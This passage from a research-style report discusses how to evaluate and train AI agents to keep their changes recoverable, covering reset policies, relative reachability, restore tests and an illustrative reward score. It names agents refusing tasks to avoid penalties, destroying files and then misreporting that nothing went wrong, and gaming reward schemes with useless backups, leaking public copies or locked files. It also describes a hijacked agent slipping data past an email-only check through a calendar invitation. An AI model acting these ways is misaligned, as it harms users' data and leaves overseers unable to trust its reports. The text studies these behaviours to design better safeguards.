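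The gap is wider for agents that keep memories and permissions from one task to the next. *Always-On Agents* classified 435 works related to these agents and found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting, recovering or deleting it. Most tests treat each task as a fresh start, so they would miss a false memory that an agent saves in one task and acts on in a later one.

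The survey proposes a test called the Always-On Evaluation Protocol. It gives an agent a stream of events, such as a withdrawn permission or a request to delete something, then inspects the agent's stored records instead of grading its answers. An agent that replies correctly but leaves an item it was asked to delete in a summary would lose marks. A pilot version showed that current memory software doesn't expose some of the information needed for scoring.

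## Rewarding agents for preserving an undo path

A score that ignores the undo path matters more in training than in testing, because training shapes what agents do. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the task is to free disk space, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, an agent that copies old photographs to an archive before deleting them gets the same reward as one that deletes them without a copy. If the developer also deducts a little for every extra step, to make agents faster, the careful agent scores lower, and training gradually removes the habit of copying.

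A finer grading scale doesn't necessarily reward an agent for preserving an undo path. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades the actions of hijacked agents on seven levels. An irreversible action that affects only the user ranks one level above a reversible one, whereas a pass-or-fail score would treat the two alike. But the scale fixes the reversibility of each tool in advance. Deleting a file always counts as irreversible because the simulated drive has no restore command, so an agent that copied the file first would get the same grade as one that didn't. To give credit for the copy, a scorer has to check whether it can restore the file.

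### Reset policies

Robotics researchers faced a related problem earlier, because a robot that learns by trial and error leaves things out of place after each attempt, and a person usually has to put them back. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trained two policies (rules for choosing actions) together. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to return everything to its starting condition.

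The reset policy also provides a safety check. As it learns, it estimates Q(s, a), its expected reward after the robot takes action a in state s. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one 0, Q is the probability that a reset will succeed. Before each action by the forward policy, the system checks Q. If Q is below a threshold, the system cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. A person steps in only after repeated resets have failed.

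In a simple grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78% without lengthening the training. In a simulation of a robot pushing a puck, the method learned somewhat more slowly than ordinary training but reached the same reward with half as many manual resets. Robotics research on resets continues, for example in *Back to Base* (Begzadic, Shinde and colleagues, 2025), which studies how a robot can return safely to a place such as a charging station without human help.

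A software agent could learn, in the same way, that deleting a file without a copy makes a reset unlikely to succeed. It would have to learn this in a simulation, because its estimates of whether a reset will succeed are poor at first and early mistakes would destroy real files. Restoring the starting condition is also the wrong goal for shared work, because it would mean removing a paragraph that a colleague had since added.

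### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, took a different approach. They subtract a penalty from the agent's reward according to how many possible states of the world its actions have put out of reach. The reward for each step becomes r − βd, where r is the ordinary task reward, β sets the importance of the penalty, and d is:

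d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, and s′ is a baseline state. The sum covers every possible state x, and |S| is the number of states. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can eventually reach x and 0 if it can't.

Take a folder with two unique files, each of which is either present or missing. That gives four possible states, and an agent that starts with both files can reach all of them. The baseline in this example is the folder with both files present:

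| Agent's action | States still within reach | Penalty d |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Deletes one file without a copy | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Deletes both files without copies | 1 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Deletes both files but can restore them from copies | 4 of 4 | 0 |

A simpler measure checks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It gives the full penalty of 1 whether the agent loses one file or both, so after the first loss the agent has no reason to spare the second file.

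Krakovna and colleagues showed in small grid worlds that the choice of baseline can itself create bad incentives. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt because eating it would be irreversible. An office agent with the same incentive might stop a colleague from deleting an old draft.

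Another possible baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This solves the sushi problem but can lead the agent to undo its own good work. In a second grid world, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Some versions of the agent then put the vase back on the belt, because it would have broken if the agent had never acted. Similarly, an agent might rescue a report from a folder that is about to be emptied, collect its reward and return the report to the folder.

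Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. Once the vase is off the belt, the baseline for the next step also has it off the belt, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. To detect delayed harm, the method also predicts what would happen next if the agent did nothing more. With this baseline, relative reachability gave near-optimal results in the sushi and vase worlds, and in a third world where the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner.

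The exact method compares every pair of states, which is impossible for a real computer because its files can have too many possible contents. Doing nothing can be a poor baseline. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes, so an agent judged against that baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The formula also gives every state equal weight, although losing a family photograph matters more than losing a temporary file.

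*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a later method, which rewards an agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. Undoing a particular change could be one such task. A tester can then attempt that task directly, without calculating which of the many other states are still reachable.

### Training with a simulated user

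OpenAI found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. The company therefore simulated a user who made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent for not reverting them (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). It also instructed the agent, through its command-line program, to ask about such conflicts before continuing.

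GPT-5.3-Codex avoided damage better than its predecessor, but OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of this training from other differences between the models. An agent could also earn the reward without learning which changes are its own or how to remove them.

OpenAI later trained agents on that harder task, and GPT-5.5 succeeded at it far more often than earlier models. As OpenAI describes them, neither reward requires the agent to save anything beforehand. The reversion reward might still encourage saving, because an agent with a copy of the old files is more likely to restore them correctly. But the agent would have to learn during training that it may later be asked to revert. If such requests come only in tasks that are obviously about reverting, the agent may not save anything in other tasks.

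### What OpenAI's published rules say about backups

The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, goes further than these rewards. In the version dated 27 October, OpenAI (2025) tells models to prefer easily reversed approaches, especially those they can reverse without the user's help. Before an irreversible action, the model should try to limit the damage if its plan fails. The Model Spec suggests measures such as backing up the current state, trying the action in a dry run, and recording what the model did and how to reverse it.

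In one example, a user wants to delete old promotional emails, and the model proposes archiving them instead so that the user can recover any that turn out to matter. Under the rules, models should also assume that their actions have real effects, even if they suspect a test. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise calls for agents to fill in missing details while controlling their side effects.

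The Model Spec lists backups as one option among several, and OpenAI's public tests don't show how often its agents make them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of 596 prompts on which GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the rules 87% of the time, but the prompts cover only text conversations. OpenAI tests agents' behaviour internally.

Even a good rule can fail, as the PocketOS incident showed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) proposes giving the file system more of the information and control that agents now have. Training still matters for changes that no automatic snapshot covers, such as changes to an outside service's settings, which an agent could record first.

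### A restore test

A test can reward recoverability directly by trying to undo what the agent did:

1. Testers build a workspace and keep an exact record of it where the agent can't reach it.
2. The agent carries out a task that involves changing or deleting things.
3. A simulated user makes some ordinary edits, then rejects some of the agent's changes.
4. A separate restorer, which may be a program or another agent, receives the workspace and any copies and notes that the agent left. It has no memory of the run and only the access that the user would have.
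5. The restorer tries to undo the rejected changes.
6. A program compares the result with the target, which is the prior state of the rejected items together with everything the user wanted to keep.

The restorer has to be separate from the agent that made the change, because an agent's own report is weak evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* cites an agent that reported no problems immediately after erasing a file. An agent that has just read a document may also be able to restore it by retyping it from its context, but that context will be gone if the user discovers the mistake a month later.

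For the comparison, testers could adapt a measure from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which divides the number of matching items by the total in a reference state. They should count only the rejected changes and any later edits that the restore damages, because measuring the whole workspace would hide most losses. If an agent wrongly deletes ten of 1,000 files and the restorer recovers none, 99% of the files still match. With the narrower count, if the restorer recovers eight of the ten files and keeps all the later edits, the unrecoverable share is 20%.

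The same paper notes that two runs of one model on one task can end differently even when nothing goes wrong. The target should therefore come from the record made before the run, with the user's edits added, rather than from a second run.

A failed restore may be the restorer's fault. Testers can check this by giving the restorer a workspace with a known good backup. If it fails there too, its other failures are little evidence against the agent. An unusually skilful restorer can make an agent look better than it is, because it might piece a file together from scraps that an ordinary user would never find. Using the same restorer for every agent at least keeps comparisons fair.

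### Finding the step where recovery became impossible

The restore test shows whether recovery is possible at the end of a run. In October 2026, Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, described a related probe that can find the step where a failure became unavoidable. They used τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers and the final database determines whether they succeeded. For each failed run, the probe works as follows:

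1. It replays the agent's actions up to a chosen step on a fresh copy of the database.
2. It applies the correct actions from the benchmark's reference solution.
3. It checks whether the database now matches the correct final state.
4. It repeats this for every step in the run.

A step makes failure unavoidable if the correct actions would still work just before it but not after it. Only 66 of 596 failed runs (11.1%) contained such a step. The share was 36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for retail tasks. In most of the other failed runs, the agent gave up while success was still possible.

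Results can depend greatly on how a successful repair is defined. Naagarajan and Streif also replayed 198 runs by a coding agent and tried to apply the reference repair. They counted 7.6% of the runs as recoverable when the repaired code had to pass its tests, and 47.6% when the repair only had to fit the altered files.

Replays can also go wrong. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), which replays the actions of agents that operate a computer through its screen, reports that timing differences sometimes lead to a different state, so it allows up to three attempts. Naagarajan and Streif check their probe by replaying complete runs and comparing the results with the benchmark's scores. They left out one set of airline tasks because only 80 of 100 replays matched.

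The probe measures whether an agent could still finish its task, not whether a user could undo its changes. If a coding agent deleted a file of notes that no test uses, the reference repair would still pass. To measure undo, testers could run the restorer instead of the reference repair and compare the result with the prior state instead of the correct final state.

If an agent copies a folder at step 3, changes the original at step 5 and deletes the copy at step 9 to save space, the restore would succeed after every step up to 8 and fail after step 9. Training could then penalise step 9 alone instead of the whole run, which would also discourage the useful copy at step 3. Restoring after every step would be slow, but if lost data never comes back, testers can use a binary search, which takes about six restores for a run of 50 steps.

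### An illustrative score

The restore test could feed into a reward such as this one, whose numbers are purely illustrative:

score = success − 0.5 × u − c

Success is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. The variable u is the share of the harmful change that can't be recovered, from 0 to 1, and c is the overhead of protection, such as time and storage.

Suppose an agent completes its task but deletes a file the user needed, without keeping a copy. It scores 1 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.50, losing 0.5 for the unrecovered file. A second agent makes the same mistake but saves a copy first, which adds 0.02 of overhead. The restorer recovers everything, so this agent scores 1 − 0 − 0.02 = 0.98. If the reward were only success minus overhead, the first agent would have scored 1.00 and the second 0.98.

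The advantage of saving a copy depends on p, the fraction of deletions that are harmful. An agent that never saves scores 1 − 0.5p on average, while one that always saves scores 0.98, so saving scores higher only if p is above 4%. Serious mistakes are probably much rarer than that in ordinary work, so training on ordinary tasks could teach agents to skip the copy. Testers can avoid this by having the simulated user reject changes more often than a real one would, or by trying to restore every deletion, harmful or not. They would have to exempt data that the user wants permanently erased.

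The weight of 0.5 is also too low for irreplaceable data. An agent that finishes its task by destroying such data scores 0.50, while one that stops to ask and never finishes scores 0. With a weight above 1, stopping would score higher.

### Ways to game the score

Agents in training often find ways to earn a reward without doing what its designers intended. The table applies the illustrative score to four possible shortcuts, with invented overheads:

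| Behaviour | Success | u | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the whole disk before a small change | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Makes a backup that doesn't restore | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Saves a working copy at a public web address | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Refusing to act earns nothing here, but it becomes attractive if the penalty for harm is high or the developer gives credit for stopping. The remedy is to give that credit only when the agent has done the work needed to justify stopping. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule in the SafeActBench benchmark. In 175 of its cases, the right decision is not to act, and an agent passes only if it first gathers the required evidence. The best of ten combinations of model and agent software passed 72.6% of these cases.

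When Lin and colleagues asked agents to judge a proposed action, most combinations were right more than 90% of the time. Asking an agent whether it should stop is therefore a poor substitute for checking what it investigated. In SafeActBench, an ordinary program checks this, so developers could use the same rule in training. But Lin and colleagues tested finished models, so it remains unproven whether training with the rule would reduce empty refusals.

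Copying everything is a problem only if it wastes resources. A copy-on-write snapshot of a whole disk may use fewer resources than choosing individual files, and an agent that takes one deserves a high score. The penalty for overhead should therefore depend on the storage and time actually used, including storage for copies that the agent never removes. How large the penalty should be is an open question, because agents will keep unnecessary copies if it is too small and stop making copies if it is too large.

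The restore test already catches backups that don't restore, because a file gets no credit just for being called "backup". Testers can also vary the kinds of data and wait until after the run to choose which changes to reject, so that agents don't learn to protect only what is checked. They can erase the agent's own machine before the restore, so that a copy kept there gets no credit.

An agent might also lock a file after changing it, so that nobody can edit it and the change is easier to undo. This is the sushi problem again, and testers can deal with it by counting every legitimate edit that the agent blocks as harm. These checks measure recovery directly in the test, but it is unproven whether the habit of saving would carry over from simulated folders to unfamiliar services.

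The most serious flaw in the score is that it can reward copies that leak secrets, since a public copy restores perfectly. The remedy is to plant fake passwords in the workspace and fail the run if one ends up where outsiders can read it. A run that fails this way should score lower than a refusal, because no restore can reverse a leak.

Such a check has to cover every way data can leave. In one of Owiredu-Ashley's tests, a defence removed the agent's email tool. The benchmark's own check, which looked for an email to the attacker, recorded no successful attacks, but in one run the agent had passed information to the attacker through a calendar invitation. A search for fake passwords could also miss one that the agent had encrypted or reworded, so this remedy remains unproven too. Developers can reduce the risk by giving the agent a private place for its copies and blocking it from saving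 them anywhere else.
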